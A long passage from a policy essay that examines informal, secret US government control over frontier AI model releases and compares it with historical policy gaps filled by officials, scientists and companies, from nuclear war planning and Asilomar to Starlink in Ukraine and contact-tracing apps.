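According to the index, the 28 messages told developers which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. The government wanted to keep them secret because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. It seems that developers proposed customers and officials approved them. This supports the main point made by CNBC's sources and is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that the scope of a release is "entirely" up to the companies.

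As of early November the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, lists other questions that outsiders cannot answer without it, including whether a developer may share a covered model with foreign governments. That question matters to bodies such as ENISA, which waited months for Mythos and could not check whether American officials had a say in the delay.

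### Who decided on a release

Suppose a small security firm that protects several hospitals is left out of the early release of a model that attackers will soon be able to use. The developer tells the firm that the government has to clear each customer, but the White House says the companies decide. The firm then requests the list of approved partners, and the government refuses because the list is a company's confidential information. The firm cannot find out whether the developer failed to propose it, an official rejected it, or nobody considered it.

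When Anthropic chose the first partners for Project Glasswing, critics knew who had made the decision. An official who openly refused a licence would also be easy to identify, and the applicant might be able to appeal. An informal government request combines the disadvantages of both arrangements. The company announces the decision, so it looks like an ordinary business choice, but officials shape it using unpublished criteria and without accepting responsibility for it.

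This arrangement may sometimes suit both sides. Officials can influence a release without defending a rule in court or before Congress. A developer can blame the government for a delay it might have wanted anyway, or point to government testing if the model later causes harm. OpenAI plainly disliked the delay of GPT-5.6, and there is no evidence that it did either of these things, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

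### Speed and discretion in an emergency

Governments have the strongest case for acting without a published rule when officials discover a serious danger in a model that people are already using. Ordinary rulemaking requires a draft, public comment and a final text, which usually takes many months, while attackers could exploit a powerful model within hours. A public notice explaining the weakness would also help them find it. AI capabilities change so quickly that a threshold written in January might cover the wrong models by summer. Publishing the full test could also help a developer train a model to pass it.

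Private negotiation can also be faster than a formal proceeding. Anthropic and the government settled their dispute in 18 days, while the company's lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation have been going on since March. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic, accepts that the order against Fable 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

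But these reasons justify an urgent order much better than they justify keeping the terms secret for months afterwards. Officials can publish the kinds of capability that will trigger a review without publishing the test questions. They can also explain an emergency order to the company immediately. The need to keep details from attackers doesn't justify withholding them from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem and says the letter it received left them out.

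Critics agree more about the problem of secrecy than about how to fix it. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the export-control order, the GPT-5.6 request and the framework together amount to licensing without a statute. He worries about favouritism, and imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that under the present system nobody could find out if it did.

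On the right, The Blaze objects to "arbitrary guardrails" and fears that 30-day pauses will give China time to catch up. At Kessler's hearing, Republican Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Conner wants Congress to build a full system for overseeing frontier models. The Blaze would presumably dislike that, so their shared complaint might not produce a law.

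The Atlantic Council's proposal is meant to preserve the government's power to act quickly while limiting how officials use it. The Commerce Department would publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, what notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. The government would have to find broad, ongoing harm before ordering a company to suspend a public model. It would send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

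The expiry date would not have helped Anthropic's customers, since the government lifted its order in less than 30 days. The written finding would have made more difference, because CAISI would have had to say in June whether it considered the weakness dangerous, and Anthropic could have responded to a specific finding. However, developers might share less with CAISI if their disclosures could lead to an order against them. The Atlantic Council recognises this, and would not let the threshold for a review depend on what companies volunteer.

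### Existing law and the new Congress

On 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that "in the next week or two" the Super Intelligence Task Force would set out all the federal laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Michael is vice chair of the task force, which Trump created to set AI policy. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, because otherwise Congress might write a law that "could kill the industry". Companies sometimes adopt voluntary limits for the same reason.

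On 3 December the Justice Department, rather than the task force, issued a nine-page memo on how companies should use AI within existing law. The department promised to prosecute misconduct involving AI but said it would not become a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo draws on the White House accord of September in calling for rigorous internal controls, so the accord may influence how prosecutors judge a company even though it has no penalties of its own. But a developer cannot learn from guidance on criminal law whether the NSA will count its next model as covered, or how long officials will want it to wait.

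Congress may get the framework before the public does. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how agencies have handled AI, including export controls (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not allow the government to withhold records from Congress. The president could still claim executive privilege over some of them, and several generations of models could be released before a court fight over that claim ends.

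## Earlier gaps filled by officials and scientists

With no law to guide them, OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether to report a user to the police. Public employees have long made decisions of this kind. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public directly and have wide freedom in how they treat people. He argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a state may promise every poor defendant a lawyer, but in practice its policy for some defendants is a lawyer who arrives at the trial without having interviewed them.

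### Why routines become policy

Lipsky's explanation starts with the discretion of officials such as police officers, who choose whom to arrest, and teachers, who choose whom to suspend. Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce this discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that workers could follow only the most basic ones. Police officers had to choose which offences to act on because they saw far more than they could handle. The public also wants some discretion, since few people would like a judge to ignore the circumstances of a crime.

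Resources are scarce too. Legal aid lawyers each had perhaps 80 to 100 clients but were actively working on about a dozen cases. In one court, 72% of cases took a minute or less. Workers under this pressure develop shortcuts that their agency could not function without, even if managers officially forbid them. A bigger budget may not solve the problem, because demand for a public service tends to grow with supply.

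The third condition is unclear goals. Prison officials and social workers are responsible for rehabilitating offenders, though experts disagree on what works. When an agency's aims are vague or conflicting, its workers have to decide which aim matters most, and it is hard to measure whether they decided correctly.

The main objection to Lipsky's theory is that elected bodies still set the limits. They decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much it is worth and what counts as a crime, so front-line workers only fill in the details. Lipsky concedes that officials at the top shape "the major dimensions of public policy". This narrows his theory but does not refute it, because a limit restrains workers only if they have time to apply it and somebody checks that they do. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticises him for paying too little attention to managers,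 who also have a good deal of discretion. Generals and their planning staffs, for example, had far more influence over American nuclear targets than bomber crews did.

### Nuclear targets after 1948

Three years after Hiroshima, the United States had no agreed policy on using atomic weapons. In the spring of 1948 President Truman rejected the military's first atomic war plan and asked for one without atomic bombs, but his defence secretary later reversed the order. It was not even obvious that the president alone would decide on their use, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*. In September, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the National Security Council, a body of the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign affairs, addressed the question in a paper called NSC 30.

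NSC 30 reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president but advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use them. The council feared that even discussing limits might make Soviet leaders doubt American resolve. It called the choice of targets "primarily a function of military selection" but also wanted political judgement to play a part, so that a war would serve the country's lasting aims. It set up no procedure for this. In a paper in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), the historian David Rosenberg concludes that NSC 30 left the military completely free to plan, and that the United States had no detailed national policy on using nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974.

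Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, did most of the planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, gave it broad categories of targets. They began with Soviet cities and industry, added targets that would slow an invasion of Western Europe, and in August 1950 gave top priority to Soviet forces that could deliver atomic bombs. SAC had few suitable bombers (35 in the spring of 1948) and knew little about Soviet air defences, so it planned to hit everything in one huge simultaneous attack to overwhelm the defences and bring more crews home.

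That routine largely cancelled the Joint Chiefs' priorities, since the order of importance hardly matters when every target gets hit at once. It fits Lipsky's account of a shortcut that becomes policy. SAC kept the same approach after 1955, when the shortage that led to it was over and SAC had about 1,200 bombers ready for war.

The categories also increased the demand for weapons. Once Soviet bombers were the top priority, every airfield that could handle them was a potential target, and by 1955 planners had identified about 960. As intelligence improved, planners found more targets, which justified more bombs. The American stockpile grew from 2,280 weapons in 1955 to more than 23,000 in 1961. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg, 1983) gave the first detailed account of how presidential policy, military strategy and SAC's planning interacted to produce this growth.

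Some officers noticed that SAC's plans differed from national policy. MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* describes a briefing at which one of them asked SAC's commander, General Curtis LeMay, how the two fitted together. LeMay replied that a promise never to strike first sounded fine, but he thought the country would strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough.

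### The first integrated war plan

By 1959 several commands had nuclear weapons and were aiming at many of the same targets. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Nathan Twining, wanted the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to write a single plan for all of them. The Navy objected that the Joint Chiefs would struggle to review a plan they had not made. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the dispute through declassified documents. SAC cited its powerful computers as one reason it should write the plan, but the Navy found that computers did less than 5% of the targeting work. President Eisenhower settled the dispute in August 1960 by approving a joint planning staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, with SAC's commander in charge. By December the staff had completed the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62).

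The Joint Chiefs told the planners how likely they wanted each kind of target to be destroyed. These percentages looked technical but largely determined how many weapons the country needed. Suppose a weapon has a 70% chance of destroying its target and weapons succeed or fail independently. One weapon leaves a 30% chance that the target survives, two leave 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and four leave less than 1%. Raising the chance of destruction from 70% to about 90% therefore doubles the number of weapons, and raising it to 99% doubles the number again. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave almost the same ratios in February 1961, saying that lowering a 90% standard to 70% would halve the force required, while raising it to 99% would double it.

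The planners often went beyond what the Joint Chiefs had asked for. The Chiefs wanted at least a 75% chance that the necessary weapons would reach their targets, but the plan averaged 85% and reached 97% for about 200 targets, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007). The plan also exceeded the Chiefs' limits on radiation. Planners counted only blast damage, not fire or fallout, so they assigned more weapons than they otherwise would have. They would have used three 80-kiloton bombs to destroy a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated.

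With enough warning, the United States would have sent 3,267 weapons against 1,060 aiming points. The planners expected about 285 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China. None of those people had any say, and many lived in China, which might not have been at war with the United States. General David Shoup, who led the Marine Corps, asked whether the plan could leave China out if it was not in the war. SAC's commander, Thomas Power, reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of it "because it would really screw up the plan". Fallout would also have reached allied countries.

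The plan also restricted the president. He still decided whether to go to war, but by then he had little choice about what kind of war it would be. He could withhold some attacks, such as those on cities, but the planners had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole and warned that leaving parts out could endanger the nation's survival.

Eisenhower's responsibility for this is disputed, even within Rosenberg's own work. In Burr's summary of the 1983 article, Eisenhower shared the Army's and Navy's doubts but could not change the outcome. In the 1994 paper, Rosenberg writes that the absence of limits reflected Eisenhower's own beliefs. Eisenhower thought a more terrible war would be easier to deter, and limits might have helped Democrats who accused him of weakness. In 1953 he had rejected a proposal by the then chairman of the Joint Chiefs for a graduated policy that would attack enemy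 forces first.

Both accounts can be right if Eisenhower changed his mind when he saw the details. In November 1960 he sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with a letter giving him almost the authority of the defence secretary. SAC cooperated only because of that letter. After Kistiakowsky reported back, Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him. He had deliberately left the gap open for years without knowing in any detail how SAC was filling it.

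### Civilian attempts to regain control

Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, had more success with the number of nuclear weapons than with the plan. His office took over the formal statement of how many the country needed. The Joint Chiefs' requirements would have doubled the number by the end of the decade, but the stockpile levelled off at about 32,500 in the mid-1960s.

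He also approved new guidance for the war plan, over SAC's protests. The plan completed in 1962 had five options, which began with Soviet nuclear forces and added other military targets and then cities. It allowed the president to spare China, Eastern Europe or the governments in Moscow and Beijing. But every option used thousands of weapons, and critics called them "five options for massive retaliation". Later guidance even raised the required chance of destroying the most important targets to 95%, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018).

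Technical limits were part of the problem, along with military resistance. Until the mid-1970s, retargeting the whole Minuteman missile force took up to 90 days, and retargeting a single missile in an emergency could take nine hours. So a president could not quickly order a large missile attack that nobody had prepared. Warning satellites and faster retargeting made smaller options practical only in the 1970s.

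The gap in policy closed, at least on paper, in 1974. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), President Nixon approved guidance on limited attacks, and civilian defence officials used it to direct commanders to prepare a range of options. The structure of the war plan did not change fundamentally until later in the decade, and the planners' expertise gave them influence for even longer. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) reports that in the early 1990s very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the plan, and that SAC's successor used its skill in nuclear analysis to contain proposals for deep cuts.

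### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. No American law covered such work, and nobody knew how dangerous it was.

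In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have complied. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to prepare guidelines and called for an international meeting.

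About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chaired the organising committee (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*). The participants agreed to resume most of the postponed work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits because no available precautions seemed good enough.

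The NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments. A university that broke them could lose its NIH funding, so less than two years after the voluntary pause began, public funding depended on following safety rules. The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. They also left the NIH both funding the research and policing it.

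### The citizens' panel in Cambridge

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of containment. Some Harvard scientists opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, doubted that researchers should decide what risks their neighbours would take. In July the council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such experiments for three months, and it later extended the suspension.

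The city then appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. A businessman chaired it, and the members included a nurse, a doctor and an engineer. They spent about four months studying the NIH guidelines and hearing from scientists on both sides, who cross-examined each other in one session. In January 1977 the panel recommended letting the research go ahead under the guidelines with some additions, such as requiring laboratories to test their bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics and to try to detect whether any had survived in laboratory workers. The council made these recommendations law in February.

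The panel accepted most of what the scientists had written, which is some evidence that they had not simply written rules to suit themselves. But it also found precautions worth adding, and it gave the rules the agreement of people who lived near the laboratories, which neither Asilomar nor the NIH could provide. The process delayed work at two universities by about seven months. That seems modest for a technology whose risks nobody could yet estimate well, though scientists racing to publish might have disagreed.

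### Whether Asilomar kept the question too technical

The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, both of which the new techniques might eventually make possible. Critics argue that this choice decided who was qualified to speak. Biologists are the obvious people to ask how likely a bacterium is to escape, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should redesign human beings. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, describes those present as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

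Berg and other defenders reply that they had only a few days and that laboratories were waiting to resume work. Trying to settle the future of human genetics in the same meeting would probably have produced no agreement on either subject. Reporters also attended, so the discussion was less private than Kennedy suggested. Scientists had raised the alarm themselves when they could have carried on quietly.

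The reply is persuasive about the order in which to take the questions, but it does not explain why the people potentially at risk had almost no part in the safety discussion. That discussion involved judging how much danger was acceptable as well as estimating how large the danger was. Cambridge showed that people without scientific training could take part in that judgement without halting research.

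Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines the following year and later exempted most experiments, but it kept the system of containment levels and local safety committees. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the rules agreed at the conference as the model for the NIH's current guidelines, but notes that the conference's broader implications remain controversial.

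### How far the comparison with companies goes

AI companies also make policy through settings that look technical. When Anthropic decides how readily a classifier should block requests, it also decides how many security researchers will have legitimate work blocked for each attacker stopped, much as the choice between 90% and 99% determined how many bombs the country built. Lipsky's point about scarce resources applies too. If a company's reviewers can examine only some of the accounts that software flags, any shortcut they use to choose which ones will help determine which threats reach the police.

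Unlike a company, SAC had superiors who could overrule it: McNamara could rewrite its guidance and refuse to buy the weapons it wanted, and a president could dismiss its commander. Even so, civilians needed more than a decade to get a plan with genuinely limited options. Defence Secretary Hegseth could stop buying from Anthropic and try to exclude it from other business, but he could not order it to remove its two restrictions on military use, at least without the emergency powers he threatened to invoke.

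Scientists had no chain of command, but they depended on public grants, so the NIH could bind most university laboratories without waiting for Congress. The NIH and the National Science Foundation even funded the Asilomar meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Government money gives officials much less influence over a leading AI developer. Losing the Pentagon's agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.15% of its annual revenue as of August 2026.

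Companies also lack one reason scientists had to keep the 1974 pause. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have gained little without publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the breach to the colleagues who reviewed papers and grants. A developer can train a model in private and profit from it without revealing how it was trained.

The first biotechnology companies could choose whether to follow the NIH's guidelines. They did not have that choice in Cambridge, where a city ordinance applied to every laboratory, whoever paid for the research.

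## Earlier gaps filled by companies

The first biotechnology companies could consult the NIH's guidelines for university laboratories, but companies in four later cases had less government guidance. SpaceX decided where Ukrainian soldiers could use its satellites, and Apple and Google decided which kind of contact-tracing app would work properly on a phone. Three technology companies decided whether to sell facial recognition to American police. Drug manufacturers decided whether prisons could buy their products for executions.

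### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX sent terminals there, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on them to communicate and control drones. Private donors and a US aid agency paid for some of the service, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023). Musk had no military contract for it at first, according to Copp's *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (2023). The Pentagon and SpaceX had therefore not agreed on where the service would work or which operations it could support.

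In September 2022 Ukrainian forces wanted to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones connected to Starlink. The network did not cover the area, and Musk refused to switch it on because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Governments normally judge that kind of risk. Musk has also said that US sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing coverage without official approval, and that he would have provided it if the US president had told him to. If he was right about the sanctions, government rules already covered part of the decision.

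The first published account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, was more damaging to Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated it there, and CNN and The Washington Post corrected their reports, according to Snopes (2023). Isaacson then explained that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports. In the Post's correction, Musk still disabled coverage, but before the attack began, according to Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access*. Secretly sabotaging an attack would be much worse than declining to help with one, but in every version the Ukrainians asked for coverage and one executive refused.

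In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut in late September 2022 around Kherson, where Ukraine was retaking territory. SpaceX staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and Kherson. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without identifying any error, according to ARISE News. A few months before the report, Musk had said that the company would never do such a thing.

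In June 2023, the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine but kept its terms secret. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that without assurances of availability, a commercial system was "a convenience and maybe an economy in peacetime," but the military could not rely on it in a war. The government also bought Starshield, a military-grade service that runs on the same satellites, partly to get communications it could control.

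Ukraine's government made one of the clearest rules about Starlink. In February 2026 it allowed only registered terminals to work in the country, because Russian forces were using Starlink to steer drones, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*. SpaceX carried out the decision. Russian units lost their connections all along the front, but so did some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered private terminals, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*.

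The American contract was much less clear. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began disconnecting without warning above about 100 miles an hour (160 km/h). TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that terminals need to work at 450 km/h or more for Ukraine to deal with Russia's jet-powered drones. The limit was lifted on 24 October but returned in November. By the end of that month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it still hampered Ukrainian strikes on supply lines.

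Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit. In a letter to Musk, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) listed the conflicting explanations. Musk said the military and ultimately the president made decisions about Starshield, Defence Secretary Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said decisions about Starlink access were up to SpaceX. Trump denied giving the order. Sources told Banco and Slattery (2026) that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*), but sources told CBS News that it came from Musk (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

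Musk admitted limiting the civilian service. He said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes" (Associated Press, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*, 2026). A Ukrainian presidential adviser found this strange, because civilian terminals had not worked above 70 to 90 km/h since February, which is too slow for such strikes (Pitsuriak, *Musk said that Ukraine allegedly violated the terms of use*, 2026).

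So either SpaceX changed a service that the US government had bought, or officials limited it and let the company take the blame. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wants to know which. Himes (2026) argues in a letter to Musk that using commercial satellites for Starshield does not entitle SpaceX to change the service on its own, and says he finds it hard to keep supporting funding for the company's government systems until he gets answers. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Congress had not restricted any funding by 21 November. On 2 December, Rubio said that the Starshield contracts were still not final, according to LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026).

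Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* describes Ukrainian drone teams replacing Starlink with an Israeli satellite provider, mobile phone networks and chains of drones that relay radio signals. The Israeli system needs specialists on hand, Russia can jam the phone networks more easily than Starlink, and the relays are expensive and often delay the video. Switching can also mean sending a drone back to its manufacturer. People in Kyiv have no contract with SpaceX, but they depend on Starlink whenever an interceptor drone tries to stop an incoming attack.

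### Apple and Google's contact-tracing system

In the spring of 2020, many governments wanted an app that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Each phone would broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and record the codes of nearby phones. In a centralised design, an infected person's app sends the codes it has recorded to a government server, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the infected person shares only the codes their own phone has broadcast, and every other phone downloads these and checks them against the codes it has recorded.

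With the centralised design, health officials could see how the virus was moving through a network of contacts, but a government could also see who had met whom. European data-protection law applied to both designs but did not settle which one to use.

On 10 April, Apple and Google, whose operating systems run on nearly all smartphones, announced a shared Bluetooth interface for health authorities. Gould and Bailie (2020), two officials in charge of the British project, told ministers in *NHS COVID 19 App* that an app could use the interface only if it was decentralised and did not collect location data. Health ministries could still publish centralised apps, but iPhones restrict Bluetooth for apps that are not open on the screen, and only apps using the new interface could avoid that restriction. A centralised app would therefore miss most of the contacts it needed to record.

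Germany dropped its plan for a centralised app in April and launched an app on the companies' system in mid-June, according to The Week's *Coronavirus*. Ireland, Italy, Austria and Switzerland also chose the companies' system.

The United Kingdom tried to get around the restriction. Its developers built several complex workarounds, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020), and began a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. A day later they also started work on a version that met the companies' conditions. Field tests produced these results:

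| | Centralised British app | App using Apple and Google's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected, iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Contacts detected, Android phones | 69% | 99% |
| Distance between phones | Average error of about 0.5 metres in simulations, with a new algorithm | No estimate, only a score based on signal strength |
| Expected national release | Early July | Mid-August |

Gould and Bailie considered neither app ready, but they recommended the companies' system because they thought its distance problem would be easier to fix than the iPhone problem, which their engineers had repeatedly failed to solve. The government announced the change on 18 June and released the new app in England and Wales on 24 September. Privacy campaigners were delighted, partly because the original plans would have kept data for up to 20 years, according to ITPro's *UK gov abandons contact-tracing app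 in favour of Apple-Google API*.

The companies kept enforcing their conditions after the launch. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the British app that would have let people who tested positive upload a list of venues they had visited. The health service had to release the app without that feature.

France refused the companies' terms. Ministers asked Apple to relax its Bluetooth restriction, Apple declined, and France launched its centralised app, StopCovid, in early June anyway. People downloaded it 600,000 times in the first few hours, according to Eloti Designs' *Coronavirus*. After three weeks it had 1.9 million downloads but had warned only 14 people. That figure understates how well the app worked, because few people in France were catching the virus at the time and only 68 users had reported a positive test. In October the government replaced StopCovid with another centralised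 app, which became popular mainly after it began storing vaccination certificates.

The companies' choice protected people in countries where the secret police might have obtained a contact database. It also overruled elected governments that had privacy laws and courts to restrain them. Gould and Bailie noted another drawback, that an app that shares no user data is hard to evaluate. Even so, Kendall and colleagues later estimated that the British app prevented about a million infections in its first year, so the design that ministers had not wanted seems to have worked reasonably well.

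### Police use of facial recognition

In the second week of June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced that they would not supply facial recognition to American police. Congress had never set rules for police use of the technology, although civil-liberties groups had long warned that false matches could lead to wrongful arrests. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition, and said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped this would give Congress time to act. It continued to supply Rekognition to organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to US police departments and would not do so until there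 was a national law grounded in human rights.

Amazon and Microsoft held back and asked for legislation, whereas Uber had expanded first and left legislators to catch up. Congress did not pass a law. In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" (Dastin, 2021). It declined to explain why, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). The ACLU (2021), a civil-liberties group, responded that the threats from police use had not changed in a year. The one-year pause thus became a rule with no end date or stated condition for lifting it. Microsoft also kept its restriction, and in 2024 it wrote a similar one into its terms for OpenAI's models.

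The companies also decided what their restrictions covered. In 2023 IBM won a contract to build a biometrics system for the British government that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise, which had concerned mass surveillance and general-purpose products. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon's pause covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations, and the software can also find weapons and other objects in pictures. The FBI may well have stayed within those terms, but the public had to rely on Amazon's account.

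American police departments probably noticed little difference, because specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling to them. Clearview had built a database from billions of photographs on the internet. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law-enforcement officers and found that 20 owned a facial recognition system or used someone else's.

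Binding limits came from cities, states and a lawsuit. San Francisco had banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did so within weeks of the companies' announcements. Washington State passed a law in March 2020 that required agencies to publish reports on their systems and, in most cases, to get a warrant for continuous surveillance. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and in a 2024 settlement with him they agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. The Detroit rule covers matches from any company's software, whereas the three companies could restrict only their own.

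### Drugs for lethal injection

Until 2010 most American executions began with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, followed by a drug that paralyses the prisoner and one that stops the heart. Hospira, the only American manufacturer of thiopental, planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental altogether.

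States switched to pentobarbital, another sedative. In July 2011 its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, began selling it only through a specialist pharmacy that refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Other buyers had to promise not to resell the drug without permission. More manufacturers adopted similar controls over the next few years. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, did so in 2016, closing the last source on the open market of federally approved drugs for executions.

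The policy gap was narrower here than in the other cases, because legislatures and courts had decided that states could execute people. They had not decided whether a manufacturer must supply the drugs, or how far it could control a product after selling it to a wholesaler. European governments oppose the death penalty, and from December 2011 the European Union supported the restrictions by requiring exporters to get permission before selling such sedatives abroad.

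States responded in several ways:

- **Secrecy.** More than a dozen passed laws that hide the identity of suppliers. Georgia made it a "confidential state secret" in 2013.
- **Other suppliers.** Texas turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order in small batches that federal regulators do not approve.
- **Other drugs.** Florida, Oklahoma and others tried midazolam, a sedative that doctors do not normally use alone for surgery.
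- **Other methods.** Utah brought back the firing squad as a fallback in 2015, and Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024.

Some of these substitutes made executions less reliable. In 2014 Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began in Oklahoma, which was using midazolam for the first time. Investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line. Other Oklahoma prisoners then challenged the drug, but in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, partly because they had not identified a better available method. Oklahoma could no longer buy thiopental or pentobarbital. Manufacturers had refused to supply their products for executions, which helped leave these prisoners with a drug that doctors trusted less.

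The restrictions could also have harmed patients. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, the most common anaesthetic in American operating theatres. Most of the US supply came from Europe, and doctors feared that the EU would restrict exports if the execution went ahead. The governor called off the execution, and Missouri bought pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy instead.

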